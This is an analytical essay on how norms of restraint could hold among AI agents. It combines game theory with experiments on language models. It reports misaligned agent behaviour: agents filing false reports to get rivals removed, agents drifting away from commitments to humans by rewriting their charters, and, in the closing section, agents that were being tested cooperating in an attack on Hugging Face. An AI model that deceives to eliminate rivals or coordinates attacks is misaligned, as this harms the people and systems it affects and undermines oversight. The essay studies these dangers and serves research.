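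Goldstein expects this symmetry to be missing between humans and AI systems. Two human armies can spare each other's civilians because both sides have civilians to lose. An AI system that can switch between civilian and military work may have no civilians, and so nothing comparable for humans to spare in return. It may also have no territory, and its data centres may be inside human cities. Distinctions between weapons matter less to software, which is immune to disease. Even tit for tat becomes difficult, because it requires an action that counts as responding in kind.

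One reply is that today's language models share our precedents, even if they have never fought a war, because they learned from human writing, including the Geneva Conventions and a great deal about why countries keep them. This answers the part of Goldstein's argument about precedent but not the part about symmetry, because an AI system still has no civilians of its own.

The missing symmetry matters more between some agents than others. Two grid agents each have batteries, so either can respond to a theft with a similar theft. An agent that controls money and one that controls computing power would have to decide how many processors are equivalent to a frozen bank account. Goldstein borrows a remedy from the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1955 suggested publishing "price lists" of what a side would lose for each military act it committed. Such a list might, for example, match each human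 city with a particular computing cluster. Everyone could see the list, but it would work only if both sides accepted what it treated as equivalent. Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that there is a border to respect.

He also proposes building AI systems with very different architectures, so that they find it hard to coordinate against humans. But the same differences could make it harder for them to coordinate on leaving one another alone.

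### What language models find obvious

Researchers have begun to measure whether models converge on the same focal points as people. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Two partners score only if they choose the same answer. The paper reports agreement on an index where 1 is the level expected from random choice and, for a question with five options, 5 is perfect agreement.

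People who were trying to coordinate scored 2.18 on the Nottingham questions. Three of Meta's Llama models, pooled, scored 2.50, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 2.14. But when the researchers pooled seven models from these families and OpenAI's GPT-oss, the models scored clearly lower than people. Models from the same family seem to pick similar answers, and mixing families loses some of that advantage.

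One question offered a choice of five times of the week. Most people chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. When the prompt told the models that they and their human partner came from Nottingham, almost all of them chose Saturday night, and they scored 4.74. So the models contained the human precedent, as the reply to Goldstein would predict, but did not use it by default.

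Another question listed Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People favoured Florida. The researchers shuffled the order, but the models still tended to pick whichever option came first. When prompted to choose the option most unlike the others, they switched to Ontario, the only one outside the United States. With that prompt, the models scored 4.75 when guessing a partner's choice, against 2.77 for people. They agreed with one another more than people did, but on an answer that would have failed with most human partners. Longer reasoning didn't help GPT-oss, and often ended in an elaborate argument for the first item on the list.

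The same researchers also tested a game that is closer to dividing resources. Two players occupy squares on a board scattered with discs, and each decides independently who should own each disc. If they agree, the owner gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, each loses 20% of that value. Against the recorded choices of university students, the 120-billion-parameter GPT-oss did about as well as a program that assigns every disc to the nearest player, and it left few discs in dispute. The students' side averaged 32.0 points against this model and 18.8 against the 20-billion-parameter version. People and a capable model can evidently settle on the same line for dividing property, at least when they can base it on a map, but Goldstein is worried about conflicts where there is no map.

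Partners can also build conventions through practice. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs take turns describing abstract figures for the partner to identify. Over 50 turns, accuracy rose from 81% to 93% for pairs of people and from 56% to 99% for pairs of GPT-5 copies. Mixed pairs of one person and one GPT-5 copy started at 54% and reached only about 70%. People mostly used analogies, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 described the geometry. In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use short analogies. Its messages became as short as people's, but mixed pairs were still less accurate than human pairs. Describing figures is very different from respecting property, but the result is evidence against assuming that a model that writes like us also interprets things as we do.

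People also change their expectations when they face a model. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, ran a laboratory game in which each player picks a number and the one closest to a set fraction of the average wins. Perfectly rational players who expect the same of each other all choose zero. The participants chose lower numbers against language models than against people, and chose zero more often. Those who chose zero cited the models' ability to reason and, less predictably, the models' willingness to cooperate. People may therefore not follow a convention with AI agents in the same way they follow it with one another, even if the agents know the convention well.

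Copies of one model can coordinate most easily, since each can predict the others by considering what it would do itself. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing a single round against a copy of themselves. A score of −1 meant the worst joint outcome, 0 the worst symmetric equilibrium, and 1 the best joint outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types of two-player game. Many smaller open-weight models did well when both copies had to choose the same action, but several scored below −0.5 when the copies had to choose different ones. Copies tend to make the same choice, which doesn't help when one of them must yield.

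The possession rule from Sugden's example can solve this, because it depends on something outside the agents' reasoning. If B already holds the batteries, A and B have different roles even if they run on identical software. Two copies that arrive at an unclaimed resource together have no such difference to go by.

### Agents from different developers

Copies of the same model may coordinate well with each other and still clash with another company's agent. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* attributes this to training, because a system does well with partners like those it trained with, and agents developed separately may not resemble them.

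For example, A and B might share a reserve of 12 units of power, where A serves twice as many households as B. A's developer trained it to divide resources by household, which would give A 8 units and B 4. B's developer trained it to divide them equally. Each agent claims its share under its own rule, and if the claims add up to more than 12, the agents fight and each ends up with 2.

| | B claims an equal half | B claims by household |
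|---|---|---|
| **A claims an equal half** | 6, 6 | 6, 4 |
| **A claims by household** | 2, 2 | 8, 4 |

Equal division and division by household are both equilibria, but the agents fight because each is playing its part in a different one. Neither developer would have found this problem by testing its agent against copies of itself, because the copies would always have agreed.

More careful calculation may not help A and B. Claiming by household is A's best choice if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to accept that rule. Claiming half is B's best choice if it thinks A is more than 50% likely to accept equality. If training has left A 70% confident and B 60% confident, each makes the best claim given its own estimate, and they get 2 each. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls the choice of such starting beliefs the prior selection problem, and points out that these beliefs could depend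 on accidents of training, such as the random numbers used to initialise a neural network.

Human cultures offer a partial parallel. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites experiments in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Western university students offered 42–48% on average, while average offers across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Most studies find that people cooperate less when playing with someone from another culture than with someone from their own, although distrust of strangers could also explain this.

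Even very capable agents may not be able to settle this by talking, because every method for choosing between the rules favours someone. The agents first have to agree on a method, and the same dispute can start again there. They might resolve it by reasoning together about what any fair rule must satisfy, but training is not guaranteed to produce agents willing to do so.

Developers are in some ways better placed to agree on a rule in advance. They know less about which rule will favour their own system, so they have less reason to hold out for one, and they can see that any common rule is better than a fight. They could train their agents in compatible environments or build one system jointly. Agreement could also arise without a plan, for instance if early agents clash in minor ways and each company adjusts its own until the clashes stop, or if everyone adopts the same third-party bargaining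 software. If one company deploys first and its agent's rule is public, the next company does best to adapt to it. But in a close race, each may have fixed its agent's rule before learning the other's.

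## Who pays for punishment, and how punishment is abused

Two grid agents that follow the same rule can enforce it on each other because they meet every week. In a larger group, the victim of a seizure may wait a long time for a chance to retaliate. Suppose ten agents run ten regions and pair off at random each week to play the original game. If A seizes from B and only B retaliates, A faces retaliation in one week out of nine on average. Restraint is then worthwhile only if δ is at least 0.9, and with a hundred possible partners the threshold is 0.99. If every agent that meets A retaliates on B's behalf, the threshold returns to 0.5. A norm among many agents therefore depends largely on third parties, especially if the seizure has left the victim too weak to respond.

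### Leaving it to others

As with grim trigger, an agent loses nothing extra by retaliating in that game, but it loses a lot by imposing other sanctions. Suppose an agent that attacks A loses 1, A loses 3, and a single attack is enough to preserve the norm, which is worth 2 to each agent that saw the seizure. Each witness would attack if it knew that nobody else would, but prefers that another witness do it. An agent that follows the norm but leaves the punishing to others is called a second-order free rider.

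Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. If nothing distinguishes the witnesses, in equilibrium each attacks with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between attacking and waiting. The chance that nobody attacks is 25% with two witnesses and 45% with eight, so extra witnesses make punishment less likely. A rule that assigns the attack to one witness, such as the offender's nearest neighbour, would solve the problem here. It would not help if the norm were worth less than 1 to each witness, because then no single agent would gain by attacking, even though the group as a whole would.

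In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed punishing those who fail to punish, a rule he called a metanorm, and tested it in a simulation with 20 players. A player can cheat to gain 3 points, which makes each of the others lose 1. Each opportunity comes with a known chance that any given player will see the cheating, and a player cheats if its "boldness" exceeds that chance. A player that sees cheating punishes it with a probability equal to its "vengefulness". The cheat then loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. Successful players leave more copies of themselves in the next generation. Without the metanorm, vengeful players at first make cheating unprofitable, but they lose points each time they punish, so players that never punish do better, vengefulness declines and cheating returns.

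With the metanorm, players can also punish anyone they notice ignoring an offence, and the punisher and the punished each lose as much as they would in ordinary punishment. If the chance of noticing is 50%, a player that ignores an offence faces 18 potential punishers and expects to lose 81 times their average vengefulness. A player that punishes the offence loses only 2, so punishing is better once the others punish about one in forty of the lapses they notice. In all five of Axelrod's runs with the metanorm, the players ended up vengeful and rarely cheated.

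The result depends on the assumption that a single trait governs how readily a player punishes cheats and how readily it punishes those who let cheats off. If the two could vary separately, a player could reliably punish cheats but free ride by leaving others to punish those who don't. Replications have also found that the norm can collapse in longer runs, and that the metanorm fails when one group of players is more powerful than another, unless there is a more elaborate system of sanctions.

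A metanorm also requires players to know who witnessed an offence and did nothing. This is hard to establish because inaction leaves little evidence, and a grid agent that ignored A's seizure can claim not to have seen it. Abreu's two-agent scheme, which restarts the punishment if either agent refuses to take part, avoids this problem because each agent can see whether the other took part.

### Enforcement among strangers

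Pei (2023) points out in *Lecture 16* that many models of repeated games let players observe the entire history of actions, or of informative signals, whereas real people know little about what others have done. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, studied communities whose members keep changing partners and found that cooperation is possible even if each agent knows only its own experience.

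Deb and González-Díaz (2019) describe how this works in the prisoner's dilemma when players never learn whom they are facing. A player that meets a defection defects against every later partner, and those partners do the same. Among the ten grid agents, A's seizure from B would turn B into a seizer, and the number of seizers would roughly double each week until all ten were seizing. A can gain for a few weeks from partners that are still restrained. Even so, with these payoffs, restraint is the better choice for A once δ reaches about 0.79, compared with 0.9 when A's victim can recognise A but has to retaliate alone.

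This contagion has two drawbacks. A very patient victim might prefer to absorb its loss rather than spread the collapse, which makes the threat less credible. A single mistake can also end cooperation for everyone. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, showed that cooperation can survive both problems. In his main version, all the players occasionally forgive at the same time, based on a random signal they can all see, such as a published lottery number. The equilibrium doesn't require excessive patience and remains nearly efficient with small amounts of noise.

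Kandori's other main result assumes more information. If each agent carries a label showing its standing, and a fixed rule updates the label after each encounter, the community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome. Agents can then punish only the offender, but someone has to update the labels truthfully.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* associates exclusion and targeted punishment with small groups whose members observe one another accurately, and contagion with large groups that have less information. Agents that control power grids or weapons are probably few and known to one another, so they are closer to the small group. Contagion would also be a bad way to protect a grid, because it works by having innocent agents take from other innocent agents.

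### Attacking an offender or refusing to trade with it

Suppose that each pair of grid agents also trades surplus power, which is worth 0.1 a week to each side. With δ = 0.8, each side would lose the equivalent of 0.4 today if they stopped trading permanently from next week. A gains 2 by seizing, so the threat of five agents refusing to trade with it is enough to deter it. Each of the five would lose 0.4 by refusing, compared with 1 by attacking A, and would lose less if it could sell its surplus elsewhere. An agent that expects A to cheat it next loses nothing by refusing to trade, so it needs no metanorm to make it refuse.

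Beraldo and Sugden (2015) show that the option not to take part can support cooperation, even among anonymous players. In their model, players may opt out of a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual cooperation sometimes gives a player a higher payoff than cheating a cooperator. As cheats become more common, fewer players find it worthwhile to take part, so cheats have fewer players to exploit.

Agents can still be tempted to free ride when the punishment is refusing to trade with A. Once most of the others have cut A off, A will offer good terms to any agent willing to break the boycott. A boycott also fails if A doesn't need anything from the others, and a successful seizure may make A self-sufficient.

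In Ng and Shen's simulated barter market, honest agents did much better when they could refuse to trade than when they could spend resources to attack others. The market ran for 200 rounds, with saboteurs added in three waves. When agents could only send messages, the honest agents' average gains totalled 1,209. The total rose to 1,352 when agents could cut trading links and see reputation scores. When they could instead spend 1 unit to inflict 3 units of damage anonymously, it fell to 685, the lowest of the eight conditions. Ng and Shen attribute the low total to free riding, but if agents had merely declined to punish, the total should have stayed close to 1,209. In the first 50 rounds, before any saboteurs arrived, the total was already lower with sanctions (189) than without (318), so honest agents may have been punishing one another. Each condition was run only once, so some of the gap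 could be chance.

### Language models in games with punishment

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would choose to be subject to sanctions and pay to impose them. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, in which everyone gains if all contribute but each player does better by keeping its tokens. At the start of each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members.

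Members of the sanctioning group received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing the others. Each token spent gave another agent 1 token or took away 3. The agents saw what the others had contributed, but their identifiers changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation. Each agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

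| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | over 99% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
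| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 |

The first four models, which answer without an extended reasoning stage, contributed 69–94% of their tokens. The reasoning models, in the next five rows, contributed 27–63%. The model o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions, and it sometimes explained that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff.

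The paper's title presents reasoning as the cause, but o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased. The evidence is weak either way, because the high-effort version and o1-preview had only one run each. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the comparison may not hold for current models.

The results provide less evidence about willingness to punish, because copies of Llama 3.3 hardly ever met a free rider and so rarely had reason to pay for enforcement. Every model used rewards more than punishments, whereas people did the opposite. A reward in this game only moves a token from one agent to another. It has to be paid again every round to keep influencing behaviour, whereas a credible threat of punishment costs nothing as long as it works.

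*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tests how the option to punish affects contributions to a shared pool. The simulations used six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in groups of four over ten rounds. Each token in the pool returned 0.4 to every member, and players could spend 1 token to remove 3 from another. In comparable experiments with people, punishment raises final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. In the simulations, it lowered them at every model size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

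Some models also punished the wrong agents. The models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters gave more punishment to agents that contributed more, while the 32-billion-parameter model tended to punish low contributors. Retaliation doesn't explain this, because being punished in one round barely changed an agent's likelihood of punishing in the next. Teo describes the models as "static" players, which seem to pick a level of play that suits the type of game and keep to it without revising their expectations between rounds. If so, even accurate punishment might do little to deter them, because they wouldn't respond to the losses.

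Teo warns that who gets punished changes with model size and the wording of the prompt. The software that read the models' answers also counted any it couldn't interpret as zero punishment, so the agents may have faced weaker sanctions than the models intended. Because the paper is a working draft on one family of fairly small, old models, it can't show that sanctions fail on AI agents in general, but it does give a reason to test whether sanctions affect a particular agent before relying on them.

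### False accusation as a weapon

A norm of punishing offenders gives agents a new way to harm a rival, by falsely accusing it. If grid agent C convinces the others that A broke into B's systems, they will cut A off or attack it, and C can take over A's customers without seizing anything itself. Agents could allow for the accidental false alarms considered earlier by knowing how often they happen, but a liar can choose when to raise a false alarm and against whom.

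Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that language models do this without being told to. In three simulated environments, agents competed to market products on social media, to win users for a chatbot service, or to catch fish from a shared lake. The prompts listed the rules, such as a ban on deceptive claims, and agents could report violators. Agents that were removed earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

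Each run had equal numbers of compliant and misaligned agents. The researchers made some misaligned agents by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations, and others by prompting a model to win by any means. A separate language model judged which agents had actually broken the rules.

Under a naive rule that removed any agent after the first report against it, the agents trained on bad data filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot environments. The rule removed good agents there nearly as fast as bad ones. Only the misaligned agents wrote in their reasoning about using reports to eliminate competitors. In the fishing environment, most of their reports were accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that accurate reporting there was also self-interested, because an agent that overfishes hurts everyone who shares the lake, while in the other two environments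 removing any rival helps. Agents prompted to win at all costs filed so many false reports, even in the fishing environment, that most agents there were gone within three rounds.

Checking each report before acting on it helped in every setting, even when a very small language model did the checking. But a liar whose report failed the check could file another in the next round. Removing any agent whose report failed prevented this, but it sometimes also removed good agents that had made honest mistakes.

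Penalties for false reports can also discourage true ones. Ng and Shen tested a complaint system in which filing cost 1 unit. A guilty trader paid 5 units and the victim received 3, while an invalid complaint cost the filer another 2. The agents rarely used the system, and total gains were only 852.

### Reliability scores and escalating penalties

Ye and Steinhardt's better rules keep a record of how reliable each reporter has been. An agent with *v* confirmed reports and *f* rejected ones has the score

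(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

A new agent therefore starts at 2/3. When it reports another agent, its score is added to a running total of suspicion against the target. The verifier examines the target only when that total reaches 2/3, and the result then raises or lowers the score of every agent that contributed. A newcomer can trigger a check alone, but after one rejected report its score is 1/2, so its next report can't trigger a check without another report against the same target.

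A patient liar can get around this rule by mixing true reports with false ones, because two confirmed reports are enough to restore the score to 2/3 after each rejection. Counting every rejected report three times raises the requirement to six confirmed reports, but it stays at six after every rejection, so a liar willing to keep meeting it can continue indefinitely.

In the final version, each rejected report counts more than the last. With a weight of 3, the first counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9. To get back to 2/3, an agent needs six confirmed reports in total if it has one rejection, 18 if it has two and 36 if it has three. An honest agent that occasionally makes a mistake loses some influence but stays in the system, because a false report never leads to the reporter's removal. Misaligned agents are removed only when others report them.

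The table shows how well each rule separated violators from good agents when the misaligned agents were those trained on bad data. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better.

| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check every report and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
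| Reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability score with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The escalating version came first or second in 11 of the 12 tested combinations of environment and misaligned agent. But when a prompt explicitly told the chatbot agents to use reports as a weapon, it scored only 1.83, while immediately removing false reporters scored 6.83. Immediate removal works well against blatant liars, but the designer of a rule may not know in advance what kind of liar to expect.

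The populations in these simulations were fixed, so a discredited agent could not return under a new name. An AI agent that can copy itself might do that, and each copy would start at 2/3. A sophisticated liar might also try to deceive the verifier directly, which the experiments did not test.

### Accusations without a judge

Ye and Steinhardt's mechanism is only partly self-enforcing. Agents report voluntarily, but a platform checks their reports, keeps the scores and removes offenders. Because the platform bears the burden of punishment, agents have no reason to leave it to one another. The scores serve much the same purpose as Kandori's labels.

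Grid agents with no authority above them would have to examine the evidence themselves, keep their own scores and use their own resources for any sanction. They might reach different verdicts, and an agent that thinks the target of an attack is innocent will see the attack as a seizure. A metanorm would make this worse, because an agent that doubts the accusation and refuses to join in could itself be punished as a free rider. It may therefore be safer for an agent to punish before it has looked at the evidence.

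Some accusations cannot be checked. The most damaging saboteurs in Ng and Shen's market cited real trades from the public record and added invented motives, for example that a partner was saving its best terms for someone else. Other traders could confirm that the trade had happened but could not test the claim about motive. Honest traders made 1,367 trades with one another in rounds 51–100, compared with 1,912 when the saboteurs only cheated on trades.

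## How restraint spreads or collapses in a population of agents

Agents can change their behaviour without reasoning about discount factors or punishments. Operators copy the agents that earn the most and retire the others, and agents imitate whatever seems to have worked for their neighbours. A strategy can then spread because it earns more, even if no agent understands why, and a norm can disappear in the same way without anyone deciding to abandon it.

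In the standard model of evolutionary game theory, a strategy becomes more common when it earns more than the population's average and less common when it earns less. A population is evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers with any other strategy would die out, returning the population to its earlier state.

In the original grid game, played once, a population of restrained agents fails this test because a lone seizer earns more than they do. In the version with a sanction, universal restraint and universal seizure both pass. The tipping point between them is one half, which is also the level of trust an agent needed in that game.

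Repetition greatly lowers the share of restrained agents needed for restraint to spread. Suppose that each pair of agents has a probability δ = 0.9 of staying together after each round, and that some agents play grim trigger while the rest always seize. Two grim-trigger agents earn 30 each, and two seizers earn 10 each. In a mixed pair, the seizer earns 14 and its partner 9. Grim trigger then earns more on average when more than one agent in 17 uses it, so a small cluster of grim-trigger agents can take over a population of seizers.

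Even so, grim trigger is not evolutionarily stable. While nobody seizes anything, agents that would never retaliate also earn 30, so they can become more common by chance. A seizer takes 50 from each of them. Once these non-retaliating agents make up more than 44% of the population, seizers earn more than grim-trigger agents, and the norm can collapse.

### A norm that costs its followers

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang 2026) studies a harder case, in which restraint does not benefit the agents that practise it. Each agent in the model runs a farm that grows either barley or hops. An agent needs a partner with the other crop to make beer, and both must agree to the trade. It then divides its beer between humans, who drink it, and investment in expansion. In every period some farms die, and the remaining agents win the vacant ones in proportion to what they have invested. A new farm inherits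 its owner's principles.

In Chassang's model, restraint means giving up expansion to share with humans. A farm gains nothing from the beer that another farm gives away, whereas two grid agents both benefit if they leave each other's batteries alone. Chassang notes that this makes restraint harder to sustain than cooperation is in well-known models of human punishment, where groups that enforce cooperation outcompete groups that don't. His results are therefore more pessimistic than they would be for a norm that benefits the agents that follow it.

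The agents can influence each other only because they need trading partners. Chassang assumes that each agent can see its partner's principles before trading, which is a strong assumption for real AI agents.

### Why layers of enforcement unravel

Suppose every successful trade gives each partner one unit of beer. An altruist that gives away half invests the other half, while a selfish agent invests the whole unit. If altruists trade with everyone, selfish agents take over the population.

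The altruists could refuse to trade with agents that don't share, so a selfish newcomer would make no beer. But nobody checks whether a partner applies this rule, so an agent that shares but trades with anyone does as well as one that enforces the rule, and slightly better when there are a few selfish agents to trade with. As agents that trade with anyone become more common, selfish agents find partners again.

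A second rule could protect the first by having agents trade only with partners that refuse to trade with non-sharers. But then no agent checks whether others follow the second rule. A third rule would protect the second but would itself be unprotected, and so on. However many layers there are, an agent can drop the top one without penalty, and once that layer has gone, the one below it is unprotected. An entirely selfish population is evolutionarily stable, but Chassang proves that no population that shares with humans can be if it relies on a finite number of layers.

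Axelrod's metanorm avoided this difficulty only by tying both kinds of punishment to one trait. Under Chassang's solution, an agent trades only with partners that share, enforce every layer, and hold this same rule. An agent that drops any part of the rule, including the last requirement, loses all its trade with the others.

To see how large an invasion such a population can repel, let *x* be the share of invaders and *s* the fraction of beer that enforcers give to humans. An enforcer meets another enforcer with probability 1 − *x* and then invests 1 − *s*, so it invests (1 − *s*)(1 − *x*) on average. An invader can trade only with other invaders, so it invests at most *x*. The enforcers stay ahead as long as

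*x* < (1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*).

A more generous norm is easier to overturn. Enforcers who give away a tenth of their beer can repel any invaders who make up less than 47% of the population. The limit falls to one third if they give away half, and to 9% if they give away nine tenths.

### What constant change does to the norm

Evolutionary stability concerns a single small invasion, but AI agents change continually as developers update them and operators rewrite their instructions. For populations under this kind of pressure, economists use a test called stochastic stability, which Peyton Young and, separately, Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob introduced in 1993. They give every agent a small chance of changing type at random in each period. A state is stochastically stable if, as that chance shrinks towards zero, the fraction of time the population spends in that state over the very long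 run does not shrink to zero too.

Chassang applies this test to a population of *N* agents that are either selfish or enforcers. One farm changes hands at a time, and random changes are equally likely in both directions. When such changes are rare, the population almost always consists entirely of one type. A single selfish agent among enforcers starts at a disadvantage, but a few lucky draws can raise the selfish share past one third, after which the odds favour selfish agents. A single enforcer among selfish agents needs a longer run of luck, because the odds don't favour enforcers until they reach two thirds of the population.

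With *N* = 10 and *s* = 0.5, the selfish mutant's type takes over about once in 38 attempts, and the enforcer's type once in 19,683. In the long run, the population consists entirely of enforcers for this fraction of the time:

(1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1) / (1 + (1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1)) = 1/513, or about 0.2%.

The fraction tends to zero as the population grows, so the self-referring rule is not stochastically stable. The cost of sharing causes the whole imbalance, since the formula gives one half at *s* = 0.

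The norm can still last a long time before it collapses. If each of the ten agents has a 0.1% chance of changing type whenever a farm changes hands, a population of enforcers lasts for about 3,800 replacements on average. With 100 agents, the chance that a single selfish mutant's type takes over is about four in a billion billion, so rare, separate mutations would almost never end the norm. By this calculation, the norm is more fragile in small populations, and the agents that control power grids are probably few.

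The assumption that mutations occur separately is doubtful for AI agents, because one software update can change every copy of a model at once. If a single developer supplies more than a third of the agents, a bad update to its model could push the population past the tipping point, whatever the value of *N*.

### Enforcing only from a majority

Enforcers do badly in a minority because they keep giving beer away while refusing most trades. Chassang therefore considers "pragmatic" enforcers, which refuse to trade with outsiders only if their own type makes up at least half the population. They start giving beer away only at a higher threshold, which must be at least two thirds if they eventually give away half their beer. Below one half, they behave exactly like selfish agents, so they do at least as well as selfish agents at any population share.

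Chassang proves that a population of pragmatic and selfish agents, whatever its size, spends at least half its time all-pragmatic in the long run, and the fraction can be much higher. In his numerical work, pragmatic agents refuse outsiders once they make up 50% of the population, begin sharing at 85% and share fully from 95%. With these thresholds, he calculates that a population of ten is all-pragmatic about 99% of the time, compared with 0.2% for unconditional enforcers. When he added plain altruists as a third type, pragmatic enforcers again did far better than unconditional ones.

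This resilience has a drawback for humans, who get nothing whenever the share of pragmatic agents falls below 85%. Chassang defends it by arguing that a principle can survive better if its followers relax it in bad times than if they follow it until competition eliminates them. But each agent has to know how common its own type is. An agent that underestimates this stops sharing unnecessarily, and its neighbours may take that as evidence that the norm is failing.

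### A hundred farms run by language models

Chassang also tested the four approaches on agents whose principles were written in ordinary language. OpenAI's model gpt-6-luna made every decision for 100 farms over 100 rounds, and he ran the simulation ten times with each starting charter. A charter held up to ten short principles and was the agent's only memory. In each round, 40 farms changed hands. After each round, the model had a 25% chance of overwriting one of a farm's ten slots using only the latest results. It then revised the whole charter, adding anything the agent had learned about which seeds grew best.

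The altruists' charter told them to return at least half their beer to humans. The pragmatic charter, which departed somewhat from the theory, told agents to share 50% if their partner was committed to sharing and 30% if not. It also told them to relax their trading rules when the average share returned in the previous round was below 40%.

| Starting charter | Share of beer that went to humans | Units to humans | Units produced | Successful trades |
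|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer (refuses non-sharers) | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Self-referring enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

The ranking fits the theory, but only the pragmatic charter clearly gave humans more beer than simple enforcement did. The self-referring rule gave them barely more, because it raised their share but the extra refusals reduced the total.

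The share going to humans declined under all four charters. It stayed highest throughout under the pragmatic charter, and by the last 20 rounds it had fallen to about 6% under the other three. The agents rarely became openly selfish. More often, they added conditions to a commitment to humans, merged it with a goal about growth, or replaced it with a note about seeds.

Much of the decline may therefore come from rewriting rather than competition. Overwriting would replace any given principle in 2.5% of rounds, so only about 8% of farms would still have the original sharing rule after 100 rounds, even if every farm expanded equally fast. If farms that lost the rule shared nothing, humans would receive about 18% of the beer over the whole run. The altruists fell below this rough benchmark and all the enforcers exceeded it, which suggests that competition and enforcement both had some effect.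 But Chassang chose high rates of rewriting and turnover to save on computing costs, so the speed of the decline does not show how fast real agents would drift. A developer could also slow the drift by keeping the norm in a part of the charter that the agent cannot edit.

The same ranking appeared with Alibaba's small open model Qwen3-8B, where the shares ranged from 16.9% to 34.4%. In single runs with GPT-5-mini, the pragmatic charter again came first, but the self-referring rule did worse than simple enforcement under one of the two revision procedures (26.0% against 28.5%).

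### Imitation and committed minorities

A strategy can spread when agents copy one another, even if no agent is replaced. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulate agents that harvest a shared resource, can give up some of their payoff to punish one another, and vote on a common rule. In a version with simple programmed agents, each agent occasionally compares its payoff with another's, and the further ahead the other is, the more likely the agent is to copy its strategy. Cooperation among these agents faded after the researchers switched punishment off in round 15.

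In the other version, language models read about their peers' results and the rule that won the vote. The prompts contain no payoff table, which makes it harder for a model to recognise a textbook game and repeat the standard answer. Societies built from different models differed systematically in how well they sustained cooperation, so results for one model may not carry over to another.

Some agents may never imitate anyone. A committed minority, a group that keeps to its own behaviour whatever the rest do, can sometimes overturn a convention that everyone else follows. In a 2018 study by Damon Centola and colleagues, groups of people earned money by agreeing on a name for a picture. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers' confederates began insisting on another. Groups tended to switch when the confederates made up about a quarter of the members.

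Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli ran a similar naming game with language models in 2025. Agents met in random pairs and remembered only their own recent encounters, but they converged on a common name without central direction. A committed minority could then replace that name, although the size it needed varied widely between models and depended on which name was already in use.

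A committed seizer gains at other agents' expense and gives them a reason to protect themselves, whereas no agent gains by using the wrong name. In the grid game with the sanction, restraint is no longer an agent's better choice once committed seizers make up more than half of its possible partners, or more than a quarter if the victim of a lone seizure gets a payoff of −2.

Agents with different tipping points can also trigger one another's seizures. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave an example in 1978 that can be adapted to ten grid agents. One seizes unprovoked, the next seizes after seeing one seizure, the next after seeing two, and so on up to nine, so all ten end up seizing. If the second agent waits until it has seen two seizures, only the first seizes. The two populations are almost identical, so a developer could measure its agents' average willingness to seize very accurately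 and still fail to predict which outcome would follow.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, reconstructs how the agents came to cooperate. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher used about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

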